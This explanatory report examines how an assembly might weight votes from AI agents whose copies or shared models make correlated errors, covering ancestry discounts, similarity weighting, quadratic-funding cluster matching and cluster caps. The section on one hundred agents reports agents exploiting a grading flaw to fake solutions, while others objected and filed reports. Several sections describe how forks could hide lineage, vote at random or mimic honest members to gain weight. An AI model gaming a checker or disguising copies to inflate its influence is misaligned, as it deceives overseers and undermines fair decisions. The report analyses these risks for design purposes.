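| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

A and B have the same weight, a, and C has weight c. The conditions are

1.8a + 0.3c = 1

0.6a + c = 1

which gives a = 0.43 and c = 0.74. The family has 1.60 votes in total, and the cousin has more weight than either fork because its errors are more independent.

Using the tree makes a bigger difference when one branch has many forks. With 20 forks instead of two and the same correlations, the forks share 0.97 votes and the cousin keeps 0.71. The simpler formula, which uses the average correlation of all 21 relatives, would give each of them 0.06 of a vote, so the cousin would lose almost all its weight because of forks on another branch.

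Biologists face the same problem when they compare related species. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (2008) uses this calculation for species on an evolutionary tree and proves that, if every species is equally far from the root, the effective number can't exceed the total length of the branches divided by the height of the tree. The tree for the three agents has a height of 1, with a common trunk of 0.3, a branch of 0.5 that A and B share, separate tips of 0.2 for A and B, and a branch of 0.7 for C. The lengths add up to 1.9, so the limit is 1.9, compared with the exact figure of 1.60.

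But AI models don't always form a tree. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) describes merged models, which developers make by averaging the parameters of several parents, and notes that lineage records for some models are incomplete or missing. Suppose a merged model's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with those of each of its two parents, and the parents' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The formula gives each parent 0.91 votes and the merged model −0.45, so the merged model's vote for a motion would count against the motion. An assembly would be very unlikely to accept that, but it could set negative weights to zero.

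Weights calculated from a matrix can also be unreliable because the matrix is an estimate. Kohli tried this method on several sets of questions. It closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved on one set, but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. A few broad categories, such as recent forks, distant relatives and unrelated agents, may work better than a separate estimate for every pair.

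### Bara's tests of the formula

Bara tested the formula with the same small model and revenue-estimation task as in the experiment on wording. For each of 300 fictional companies, Bara set a true revenue and wrote a memo whose figures implied a slightly different one. The model read the memo up to 32 times and gave an estimate each time. Bara combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

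When the calculation treated the estimates as independent, the range narrowed with each added estimate, even though all the estimates relied on the same flawed memo. The share of ranges that contained the truth fell from 94.0% with one estimate to 26.3% with 32.

The shared-source formula did much better, but its ranges still contained the truth only 85% to 94% of the time. Bara estimated ρ at 0.33 from 100 other companies, assuming that the memo was the only shared source of error. But the model also repeated its own reading errors, with the correlation of 0.719 noted earlier. Including these repeated errors raises ρ to about 0.81, so 32 readings are worth 1.2 votes instead of 2.9. With that correction, the ranges contained the truth 94.0% to 95.3% of the time. Bara tested the correction only after the simpler version failed, so the result is weaker evidence than a planned test would be,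 but the value of 0.719 came from the other companies.

Another experiment kept the number of estimates at 16 and varied the number of memos, each with its own independent error. With one memo, ranges that treated the estimates as independent contained the truth 40.0% of the time, while ranges from the shared-source formula contained it 86.0% of the time. The gap shrank with more memos, and both methods reached 92.7% with 16 memos.

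The same model read all 16 memos, yet its estimates were almost independent when each had its own evidence. This counts against discounting votes for shared ancestry alone. If the assembly's 20 forks each inspect a different part of a bridge, their reports may deserve much more weight than 20 readings of one inspector's report.

The result may not carry over to real questions, though. The memos were synthetic and all of one type, and the companies were fictional, so the model had no earlier beliefs about them. Twenty forks inspecting a real bridge would judge every part of it using the same training, including any misconception about what a dangerous crack looks like.

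### Errors shared across developers

The assembly's 19 other members have counted as independent so far. If they are also AI agents, their independence is doubtful, even when their models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, regardless of developer.

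Later studies also found that models from different developers make highly correlated errors. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from two developers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

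*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

| Agents compared | Average ρ | Effective votes of 20 such agents |
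|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model (Liu) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Models from one family (Liu) | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| Models from different families (Liu) | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts by three developers' models (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.3 |

These figures change what the discount should be. No set of weights can remove an error that every member makes, so only the additional error that relatives share should reduce their weight. If all members' errors have a correlation of at least c, and those of the copies have a correlation of ρ, the value to use in the formula is

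(ρ − c)/(1 − c)

With Liu's figures of 0.68 and 0.47, this is about 0.40. The 20 copies together should then get 2.3 times the weight of one other member, or 11% of the total. If the assembly used 0.68 in the formula instead of 0.40, it would give them 7%.

The discount also improves accuracy much less in such an assembly. The 39 agents together are worth 2.02 independent votes with the best weights and 1.87 with equal weights. Kohli found a similar limit in practice. The nine judges together were right 72% of the time on the first set of questions, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Across four sets of questions, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of this gap, excluding the unstable method based on the correlation matrix.

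Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models by reading their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With another way of reading the verdicts, the figure was slightly higher for mixed pairs. The arithmetic explains why. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same one with probability

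0.04 + 0.16ρ

so lowering ρ by 0.1 removes only 1.6 percentage points. Making each model more accurate can achieve more.

A large panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

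### One hundred agents on one model

A Google DeepMind study from September 2026 seems to point the other way. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, researchers told 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve 71 math problems together without cheating. After the agents had properly solved 37, one found a flaw in the grading software. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, explains that the flaw let the agent redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the statement became trivially true. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

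| Response to the flaw | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used it | 9 |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5 |
| Refused and raised objections | 24 |
| Never became aware of it | 62 |

Some of the objectors filed bug reports, and one stopped work in protest. If the 38 agents that knew about the flaw had voted on whether to allow the trick, they would probably have split, so a rule based on the assumption that all agents on one model vote the same way would have been wrong for this group.

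But different behaviour in one run does not mean that ρ is low. Each agent had its own mathematical persona and saw different messages at different times, which may explain much of the split. One run is like one question, and estimating ρ takes many. ρ would be zero if each informed agent had the same chance of cheating in every run, regardless of what the others did, and high if nearly all cheated in some runs and nearly none in others. The study was not designed to measure this, and the agents influenced one another, so the split can't be treated as a set of independent judgements.

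### Problems with a fixed discount

If an assembly sets one value of ρ for each family, that value will often be wrong for particular questions. Liu tested panels of four models from different developers. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the panel never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. On graduate-level science questions, it did so 3% of the time, and its unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. On another set of mathematics problems, unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time. Agreement is therefore much more reliable on some subjects than on others, and an assembly has no record from which to estimate ρ for a new kind of question.

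Even an accurate ρ does not determine how often all the agents are wrong together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. If the number of wrong agents is always odd, the correlations are still zero, but all three are wrong on one question in four. If the number is always even, the correlations are also zero, but the three are never all wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the questions in one mathematics test, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations.

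Forks can also manipulate the estimate by voting at random on minor motions to look independent. The formula will then give them almost full votes on important motions. The assembly can limit this by setting a minimum ρ for declared relatives, regardless of their voting records.

Hiding lineage is easier still. At ρ = 0.5, a second copy adds a third of a vote if its lineage is declared and a full vote if it isn't. A controller gains even by hiding only some of the links. If it registers 20 copies as four unrelated families of five, each family gets 1.67 votes, and together they hold 26% of the assembly instead of 9.1%. Bara acknowledges that agents gain by concealing a common source, which no one can detect from their reports alone, and leaves open how to make them disclose it truthfully.

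### Votes that express interests

If votes express interests, there is no right answer for them to deviate from, so ρ as defined here has no meaning. Twenty people who want a new park are not making a shared error, even if their agents all run on the same model. Fairness between controllers would give the agents 20 votes if 20 people control them and one vote if a single person does, so the discounted count of 1.9 would be wrong in both cases.

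Correlation can even be a reason to give a group more weight in a two-tier voting system. In such a system, like the European Union's Council of Ministers, each group sends one representative, and the designer looks for weights that bring the council's decisions close to those of a popular vote. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, explain that if people vote independently, a group's fair weight is proportional to the square root of its population. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, find that if members of each group share beliefs, the best weight includes a part proportional to the population itself.

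The reason is that a united group contributes a larger majority to the popular vote. If a group has m people, each equally likely to vote either way, and their votes have a correlation of r, the typical margin between the two sides is

√(m × [1 + r(m − 1)])

For 20 people, this is 4.5 votes if they decide independently, 14.5 if r is 0.5 and 20 if they always agree. The expression in square brackets also appears in the rule for factual questions, where it reduces the weight of copies, but here it increases the weight of the group's representative. The result holds only if there are 20 people with interests of their own, so it doesn't justify giving a controller extra votes for making 20 copies.

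Shared errors can still matter in a vote on interests if agents misunderstand what their owners want. Twenty agents on one model might misread the same clause and all vote against a park that their owners would support. Discounting their votes would limit the damage, but it would also reduce the owners' influence. Letting owners review and correct their agents' votes before they are cast would address the error without discounting anyone's vote.

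## Discounting votes by similarity when ancestry is unknown

Discounting votes by shared ancestry requires a record of which agents descend from which. If 20 copies register as unrelated agents, the assembly has no such record, but it can still measure how similar its members are. Detectors use these measurements to flag suspected duplicates. A weighting rule can instead reduce agents' voting weight gradually as their similarity increases, without labeling any of them duplicates.

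### Clone-robust weighting

Berriaud and colleagues designed such a rule for a news feed in which a campaign posts many versions of one message. Each post's weight is the chance that the feed shows it, and the weights add up to 100%. The same arithmetic can divide voting weight among agents, although the paper deals with posts, not voters.

The method starts from a distance between any two participants, such as the share of past votes on which they disagreed. The distance must be zero from a participant to itself and the same in both directions, and a detour through a third participant must never be shorter than the direct route. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) had a solution only for Euclidean (straight-line) distances, but the newer method works for any distance that meets these conditions. The assembly also chooses a distance α, beyond which it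 treats participants as unrelated.

The weights have to satisfy five axioms:

- Positivity: every participant gets some weight.
- Symmetry: participants in equivalent positions get equal weight.
- Clone fairness: participants close to each other get nearly equal weight.
- Continuity: small changes in the distances change the weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding near-copies of one participant hardly affects anyone at a distance of α or more from it.

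Giving each participant one vote fails the locality test because each new copy dilutes everyone's vote. Merging all participants closer than a fixed threshold fails the continuity test because a tiny change can move a pair across the threshold.

The simplest rule that satisfies all five has four steps:

1. Pick a radius r and link every pair of participants whose distance is at most r.
2. Put two participants in the same class if they have a link to each other and to exactly the same others.
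3. Give each class an equal share and divide it equally within the class. This is the class-uniform formula: weight = 1 / (number of classes × size of own class).
4. Do this for every radius from 0 to α and average the results.

This example has six agents, A to F, and sets α to 1. A, B and C are copies, each 0.1 from the other two. D and F are each 0.4 from E and 0.8 from each other. All other distances are greater than 1.

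At a radius of 0.5, the three copies are all linked to one another, so they form one class. E is linked to D and F, but D and F are not linked to each other, so these three have different sets of neighbours and each forms its own class. Each of the four classes gets 1/4, so D, E and F get 1/4 each, and each copy gets 1/(4 × 3) = 1/12. The weights at other radii are calculated the same way.

| Radius | Classes | Combined weight of A, B and C | Weight of each of D, E and F |
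|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Six single agents | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | ABC, D, E, F | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | ABC, DEF | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Average | | 32.5% | 22.5% |

Without its copies, A would have 30%. With 20 copies instead of three, the family would have 36.2%, and no number of copies this similar to one another could raise its share above 37.5%.

### How far copies have to spread

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit. Suppose there are N participants, and an attacker adds any number of variants of one of them, all within a distance ρ of the original. If all radii count equally, the combined weight of the original and its variants is at most

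W + 2N²ρ/α

where W is the weight that the original and everyone less than α away from it had before the attack. The number of variants does not appear in the formula, only their spread.

This guarantee is weak. In an assembly of 20 unrelated members, W is 5% and 2N² is 800, so the limit is below 100% only if ρ is less than about 0.12% of α. The rule did much better in a small simulation by Berriaud and colleagues, in which an attacker added 20 close variants to a feed of 26 posts. The campaign would have had almost half the feed under equal weights, but the rule cut its share to about that of a few independent posts. In random feeds of 30 posts, as the campaign grew, its share levelled off at a value roughly proportional to ρ/α.

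The class-uniform formula gives exact figures for the assembly. Suppose the 19 other members are all unrelated and any two of the forking member's copies are the same distance apart.

| Distance between copies, as a share of α | Weight of 20 copies | Limit for any number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 7.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.25 | 16.6% | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 28.1% | 52.5% |
| More than 1 | 51.3% | 100% |

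An attacker can therefore escape the discount by making copies that differ more. In a feed, this limits the attacker, because a post that differs enough from the original no longer supports the same claim. Berriaud and colleagues suggest that the operator estimate the distance at which this happens and set α accordingly. Voting agents, however, can differ in everything the distance measures and still cast the same vote. Wording is an especially poor basis for the distance, since in Bara's experiment changing the style separated reports far more than changing the evidence did.

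Copies can also gain by imitating other people. In a feed, a post that takes weight from a rival by resembling it also repeats the rival's message, but a voting agent can match an honest member's record for months and then vote the other way on the motion the attacker cares about. If 19 copies did this to one honest member, they would share that member's 5% and leave it with 0.25%. If the attacker placed 19 copies beside each of the 19 honest members, it would hold about 95% of all weight. Positivity keeps every member's weight above zero but sets no useful minimum. The rule is safe for votes only if the distance is based on something an attacker can't vary or imitate at will.

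Members may also find their weights hard to understand. If a newcomer resembled A but not B or C, it would split their class at some radii, raising A's weight there from 1/12 to 1/6. A's weight would fall again when the newcomer left. Berriaud and colleagues prove that every graph rule with symmetry and locality has cases like this, in which one participant's departure lowers another's weight. They therefore explain weights by measuring instead how much each participant would lose if a given one gained a copy.

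### Pairwise discounts on matched gifts

Similarity discounts have had their main practical trials in quadratic funding, in which a pool of money matches many small gifts to projects. Under the original rule, from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl's *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*, a project that gets gifts of c₁ to cₙ should receive a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The donors' gifts cover part of the total, and the pool pays the rest. Like quadratic voting, the rule rewards splitting a gift among several accounts. If one account gives $20, the total is $20 and the pool pays nothing, but if the same $20 comes from 20 accounts giving $1 each, the total is $400, of which the pool pays $380.

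Multiplying out the square shows that the subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair adding twice the square root of the product of its gifts. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin proposed to multiply each pair's part by

k = M / (M + T)

T measures how much the two donors support the same projects. It is the sum, across all projects, of the square root of the product of their two gifts. The organisers choose M. A pair of donors keeps almost the whole subsidy if they rarely fund the same projects and loses most of it if they always give together.

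Without the discount, two colluders could drain nearly all of a fixed pool by giving a large enough sum to a fake project that returned their money. With it, each pair gets less than 2M from the pool however much it gives, so n colluding accounts get less than n(n − 1)M in total. If M is $1, that limit is $380 for 20 accounts and $39,800 for 200. Because colluders can still gain by adding accounts, the scheme needs an identity check, and Buterin suggests a lower M for accounts with weaker verification.

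### Comparing groups of donors

Other proposals compare groups of donors. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, has used quadratic funding since 2018, mostly for open-source software. Its *WTF is Cluster Matching QF* describes a company that tells four employees to fund a project that benefits the company. An identity check does not help, because the employees are four real people. Cluster matching adds their gifts together before taking the square root, so four gifts of $1 count as one gift of $4, which earns no subsidy on its own.

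Discounting votes by similarity requires a way to define the groups. Gitcoin tried grouping donors who had funded exactly the same set of projects, but colluders could easily appear unrelated. Five other projects give 32 possible sets, so 20 copies of an agent could each make tiny gifts to a different set and be placed in 20 different groups.

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, found that neither pairwise discounts nor simple cluster matching met their definition of resistance to collusion. They proposed connection-oriented cluster matching, which does meet it. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe its use at Gitcoin. When the rule compared two groups, it took an extra square root of a donor's gift if that donor shared any group with someone on the other side, so the subsidy grew only with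 the square root of what a group's members each gave. But Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that every gift got the extra square root, and projects received almost equal amounts regardless of their support.

The designers gave up the guarantee and adopted a simpler rule. It goes through all pairs of groups, g and h, and looks for donors to the project who belong to only one of the two. Each pair of groups adds

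√(gifts from members of g only × gifts from members of h only)

Only about 20% of Gitcoin's donors had public records of events they had attended or organisations they had joined, so Gitcoin treats each project's donors as a group. A donor's weight in a group is the share of their donations that went to that project, and each gift counts in proportion to this weight.

With this choice, all of a project's donors belong to that project's own group, so when that group is compared with any other, there is nobody on the other side. Someone who gives only to one project therefore adds nothing to its subsidy under the published formula.

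The table shows the subsidies for a project that gets $1 from each of 20 accounts, with M at $1. Gitcoin would then scale the amounts to fit the pool.

| What else each account funds | Plain quadratic funding | Pairwise-bounded | Connection-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $380 | $190 | $0 |
| $1 to a second project, the same for all | $380 | $127 | $0 |
| 10 cents to a second project, different for each | $380 | $190 | $35 |
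| $1 to a second project, different for each | $380 | $190 | $190 |

One reader of Buterin's proposal suggested applying it to voting, so that people whose past votes correlated would have less influence on the next one. Miller and colleagues give a formula for doing something similar with their own rule. In quadratic voting, the votes for an option equal the square root of what quadratic funding would pay if the voters' credits were gifts. Their formula replaces that amount with the connection-oriented one. If 20 agents each spend one credit on a motion, they normally cast 20 votes in total. Under the new formula, they cast √20, or about 4.5, if they have spent credits on nothing else, and √210, or about 14.5, if each has also spent one credit on a different motion. The total has no fixed limit, but it grows slowly when agents spend credits only on this motion, so 400 of them would cast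 20 votes.

### Effects on Gitcoin's rounds

Gitcoin began using connection-oriented cluster matching in late 2023. Miller and colleagues counted 38 funding rounds since then, of which 32 used cluster matching alone or blended with plain quadratic funding. Those 32 rounds paid out about $4 million. All eight round managers they interviewed thought cluster matching distributed money better, but four worried that it gave people less reason to take part. None of the eight worked for Gitcoin, though one of the paper's authors had worked there part-time.

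The managers' approval is weak evidence of resistance to attack, but some individual cases are more informative. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) describes 207 wallets that appeared at about the same time, gave similar amounts and funded only a project named Crypto Babes Club. Under the published formula, these wallets would have earned the project no subsidy.

Gitcoin's *GG22 Retrospective* compares the two rules on a round with 17 projects and a $25,000 pool. Giveth, a donation platform, received $2,078 instead of the $4,110 it would have received under plain quadratic funding, because many of its donors gave to nothing else. Open Source Observer, whose donors supported a variety of projects, received $2,447 instead of $872. In a round with a $1 million pool, money also moved from the most popular projects to smaller ones, which Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* describes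 as an unintended side effect. Giveth saw the same shift when it reran its own past rounds.

Several projects in the $1 million round complained. WalletX had the most donors in its category and raised the most from them, but came second in matching funds. BerryLab was 20th in its category by both number of gifts and amount raised, but 46th in matching. In Gitcoin's discussion of the results, another participant explained this by noting that BerryLab's top 50 donors had together funded 34 of the category's 153 projects, while the top 50 donors of a project with fewer contributors had supported 152. Joel Miller, the rule's main designer, also showed that projects with more varied donors tended to gain from the new rule. This confirms that the rule works as designed, but does not establish that BerryLab's donors were less genuine.

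Another project, ICDevs, suspected it had lost funding because of 46 nearly identical gifts from accounts that had also given to about 100 other projects. Miller recalculated the results without these accounts, and the project's share barely changed. Adding 5,000 more such accounts cut its share by only about two millionths of the pool. Outsiders apparently could not harm a project much by giving to it this way, although an attacker who studied the rule might find a better method.

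### Honest agreement and staged disagreement

The complaints reflect the main objection to all these rules, which is that they also discount people who agree independently. Twenty neighbours who each give $1 to their library and nothing to anyone else look the same as 20 copies of one agent, and the connection-oriented rule gives both groups no subsidy. One round manager told Miller and colleagues that people who had watched projects deliver and had independently reached the same conclusion were losing influence. In the simulated news feed, the rule discounted six similar posts from independent users along with the campaign. Berriaud and colleagues accept that independent voters will be discounted whenever the distance does not distinguish real agreement from coordination.

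A controller can easily make its accounts look different. The organisers of a 2024 round noticed that cluster matching was hurting projects that had brought in their own supporters, so they switched to an equal blend of cluster matching and plain quadratic funding. According to the *GG21 OpenCivics Collaborative Research Round Retrospective* (2024), they were also considering advising future donors with one favourite project to make a small gift to another. An attacker can do the same. In the example above, an extra 10 cents per account raises the subsidy from nothing to $35. The attacker has to give that money away, but a controller can have its accounts vote at random on minor motions for free.

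Buterin concedes that his formula disadvantages people with strong shared preferences, but argues that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have ways to organise and share costs. People from different groups often miss chances to cooperate. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen add that there is no mathematical difference between good and bad coordination. Plain quadratic funding gives the ideal result only if donors are selfish and isolated, so ordinary friendships distort it too.

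In an example from Miller and colleagues, two people benefit from one project, and a third benefits equally from another. The third person has many friends who donate for his sake, and as their number grows, his project takes the entire pool, although it helps fewer people. On this view, a discount corrects for support that plain quadratic funding would otherwise overcount. In their simulations of 25 people in five groups, the connection-oriented rule produced at least as much total benefit as plain quadratic funding, even when the groups did not match who cared about whom. The simulations covered a single project with an unlimited pool and no fake accounts.

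This argument is a good defence of discounts on subsidies, which are meant to pay for things that people would not manage to fund together on their own. It is much weaker for votes. Treating controllers fairly means giving 20 neighbours who want a library 20 votes rather than 4.5, however well organised they are. On a question of fact, accurate members also vote alike, so similar votes are poor evidence of a shared mistake.

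Better information about groups would reduce the problem. Miller and colleagues suggest that a company could use its departments as the groups, and a town could use its neighbourhoods or tax brackets. Members cannot change these as easily as they can add a small gift or a stray vote. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be a verified operator. An assembly that knew every agent's operator would not need to guess from similarity who controls whom.

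## Capping the total weight of a cluster

A cluster cap limits the share of all voting weight that each group of linked participants, or cluster, can hold. The assembly decides which participants to treat as linked, whether by common control, ancestry or behaviour. This takes less information than discounting votes by similarity, which requires a number for every small difference between agents.

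### The procedure

To apply a cap of Y, the assembly takes four steps:

1. Sort all participants into clusters. A participant with no known links forms a cluster of one.
2. Add up the voting weight in each cluster.
3. Scale down every cluster whose share exceeds Y, so that it holds exactly Y of the new total.
4. Recompute all the shares, and repeat step 3 if another cluster now exceeds Y.

Stock index publishers use this procedure to stop a few large companies from dominating an index. Anguiano's *Introducing the S&P 500® 3% Capped Index* describes a version that limits every company to 3% at each quarterly rebalancing and spreads the excess over the others in proportion to their weights.

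Step 3 refers to the new total because cutting a cluster also shrinks the electorate. After the fork, the assembly has 39 votes, and 10% of that is 3.9. If the assembly cut the 20 copies to 3.9 votes, the total would fall to 22.9 and the copies would still hold 17%. FTSE Russell's *Capping Methodology* (2025) gives a formula that avoids this mistake. In terms of votes, if q clusters are at the cap and everyone else has U votes between them, each capped cluster gets

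Y × U / (1 − qY)

With one capped cluster and 19 other members, that is 0.1 × 19/0.9, or about 2.1 votes.

Step 4 is necessary because reducing one cluster raises everyone else's share. For example, three of the other 19 members might be agents of one company, and these agents also count as a cluster.

| | 20 copies | Company's 3 agents | Each of the other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 51.3% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
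| After capping the copies | 10% | 14.2% | 4.7% |
| After capping both clusters | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Each round caps at least one more cluster, so the procedure soon ends, provided the cap is possible. K clusters with at most Y each can hold at most K × Y in total, and the shares must add up to 100%, so Y must be at least 1/K. With eight clusters, for example, a 10% cap would leave 20% of the weight unassigned. If Y is exactly 1/K, every cluster gets the same weight whatever its size.

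Index publishers run into this limit in practice. One FTSE Russell rule caps each company at 9% of the index and all companies above 4.5% at a combined 38%. FTSE Russell drops the combined cap for an index with fewer than 19 companies, the smallest number that can satisfy both caps. An assembly with too few clusters would similarly have to raise its cap.

Members of a capped cluster can still disagree. MSCI (2018), another index publisher, keeps the weights inside a capped group in their original proportions. Under the same rule, each of the 20 copies in the assembly would get about 0.11 of a vote. If 12 voted for a motion and 8 against, they would add about 1.3 votes for and 0.8 against.

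A cap has to apply to the whole cluster, because a cap on each agent rewards controllers for splitting their weight among several agents. Chaffer's purely conceptual proposal in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (2025) would limit how many tokens an agent can stake for voting and include audits for Sybil attacks. Without the audits, a controller at the limit could create a second agent and stake the same amount again. Index publishers have faced a milder form of this problem when companies issue several classes of shares. Morningstar Indexes decided to move most of its capped indices to company-level limits (*Consultation Results*, 2025), so that two classes of Alphabet stock would share one 5% cap instead of having one each.

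The cap should also be a share of the votes cast, not of all registered weight. If the assembly fixed the copies' weight at 2.1 votes in advance and only nine of the other 19 members voted, the copies would have 19% of the votes cast. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which holders of half of a DAO's tokens do not vote and small holders favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat the proposal.

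### The assembly under a 10% cap

The cap works well if the assembly recognises all 20 copies as one cluster, but the copies can try to pass as several.

| Clusters the copies pass as | Combined votes after the cap | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 20% |
| 4 | 12.7 | 40% |
| 5 | 19 | 50% |
| 6 | 19.8 | 51% |

With six clusters of three or four copies each, the cap has almost no effect, and the copies have the same majority as without it. Their share stops rising there only because the controller has run out of copies. With 30 copies in six clusters of five, it would hold 60%. If an attacker can pass off its agents as s separate clusters, its share is at most

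s × Y

This bound on dilution does not depend on the number of copies, but it is useful only if the assembly can keep the number of false clusters, s, small. At a 10% cap, ten false clusters raise the bound to 100%, where it no longer limits dilution.

Undetected copies are especially valuable to the attacker because they gain weight when the others are capped. Suppose the assembly detects ten of the 20 copies and mistakes the rest for unrelated members. The ten detected copies share 10% of the total weight. The other ten are among the 29 voters who share the remaining 90%, so they get 31%, and the attacker holds 41% in total.

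A cap also allows some gain by design. One member that adds a single copy holds 2/21 of the votes, or 9.5%, which is nearly double its original share and still under the cap. A 5% cap would prevent this, but that is the lowest possible cap for 20 clusters. If the assembly then found that two of the other members were linked, only 19 clusters would remain, and the cap would be impossible to meet. A shared-ancestor discount reduces the weight of even small families, so an assembly might use a discount for known relatives and a cap as a backstop.

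In a large electorate, a percentage cap may have no effect on an attacker. The blockchain network ZKsync gave away tokens in June 2024, and about 695,000 wallets qualified. According to DailyCoin's *Airdrops Under Attack*, analysts linked at least 46,000 of these wallets to a Sybil attack and sorted them into 660 clusters controlled by several entities. Together, the clusters had 6.6% of the wallets, but the average cluster had only about 70, or 0.01% of the total, so even a 1% cap would not have affected a cluster of that size.

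### The Combined Evidence Protocol

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, sets out a concrete design with cluster caps for AI agents, the Combined Evidence Protocol. It comes from MolTrust, the firm that runs the agent registry described earlier and would run this system too. The protocol neither counts votes nor reduces anyone's weight. It tests whether the operators that rely on a network's shared rules for agents are numerous and independent enough for their support to be meaningful. The answer is yes only if five conditions hold at once:

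- At least 31 days have passed since MolTrust fixed and published the thresholds, and no qualified party has vetoed the result.
- At least 101 operators pass a filter against false identities.
- These operators form at least four clusters.
- No operator has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33% of it.

The protocol links two operators if the overlap between their endorsers exceeds 0.8, the same test that the registry applies to agents. Operators with a direct or indirect link belong to the same cluster, regardless of their names.

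The 33% cap fits the feasibility condition, since four clusters need a cap of at least 25%. Kroehl also has a demonstration version with three clusters, which needs a cap of at least 33.3% and sets it at 34% or more. The choice of four comes from a rule of thumb for computer networks, under which a system needs 3f + 1 parts to tolerate f faulty ones. Four clusters should therefore tolerate one captured by an attacker, but they do not tolerate two. A controller with two clusters of 33% each would hold 66% of the weight, and the test would still pass if the other operators formed two more clusters.

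The assembly's procedure scales down votes, so a cluster gains no weight by growing beyond the cap. Kroehl's protocol instead fails the whole test if a cluster reaches 34%, which gives an attacker who wants to block the result a reason to let its cluster grow. A single veto from an identity that passes the filter also blocks the result. These weaknesses are acceptable if a false yes would do much more harm than a delay, but they would paralyse an assembly that has to make regular decisions.

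The protocol has never faced an attack at scale. In June 2026, Kroehl reported that it could run on a test network, but the register of operators it needs did not yet exist, and an independent security audit was still planned. Under MolTrust's technical specification, the protocol would also decide when the firm's software may begin blocking agents' actions instead of only recording violations. The specification describes the protocol as designed but not activated.

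### Attacks on cluster boundaries

An attacker who knows the threshold can make its agents just different enough to avoid being linked. Under the 0.8 rule, two agents with nine endorsers each are not linked if they share eight, because their overlap is 8/10, which does not exceed the threshold. Twenty copies could therefore share eight endorsers, have one each of their own, and count as 20 separate clusters. Kroehl acknowledges that an attacker who divides endorsements among separate groups of accounts defeats pairwise comparison altogether. The main remaining defence is that the registry requires endorsements from three fields of activity.

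Indirect links cause the opposite error by joining participants that have little in common. Suppose operator 1 has endorsers 1 to 10, operator 2 has endorsers 2 to 11, and so on. Consecutive operators share nine of 11 endorsers, an overlap of 0.82, so the rule links them. Operator 11 has endorsers 11 to 20 and shares none with operator 1, yet the chain puts both in the same cluster. Such chains can form innocently in a busy market, where customers and suppliers overlap from one business to the next.

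An attacker can deliberately join two clusters if one close pair is enough to link them. Statisticians call this way of grouping single linkage. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) describes such an attack on software that sorts malicious programs into families. The attacker finds the shortest gaps between clusters, tries placing a false data point in each, and keeps the one that does the most damage. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018) tested similar attacks. In one experiment, an attacker who knew the system completely and supplied 20% of the data raised the number of clusters from four to between seven and 14, depending on the method of attack. These experiments did not involve voters, and a real attacker would usually know less, but the thresholds and data of a public voting system would be open to everyone.

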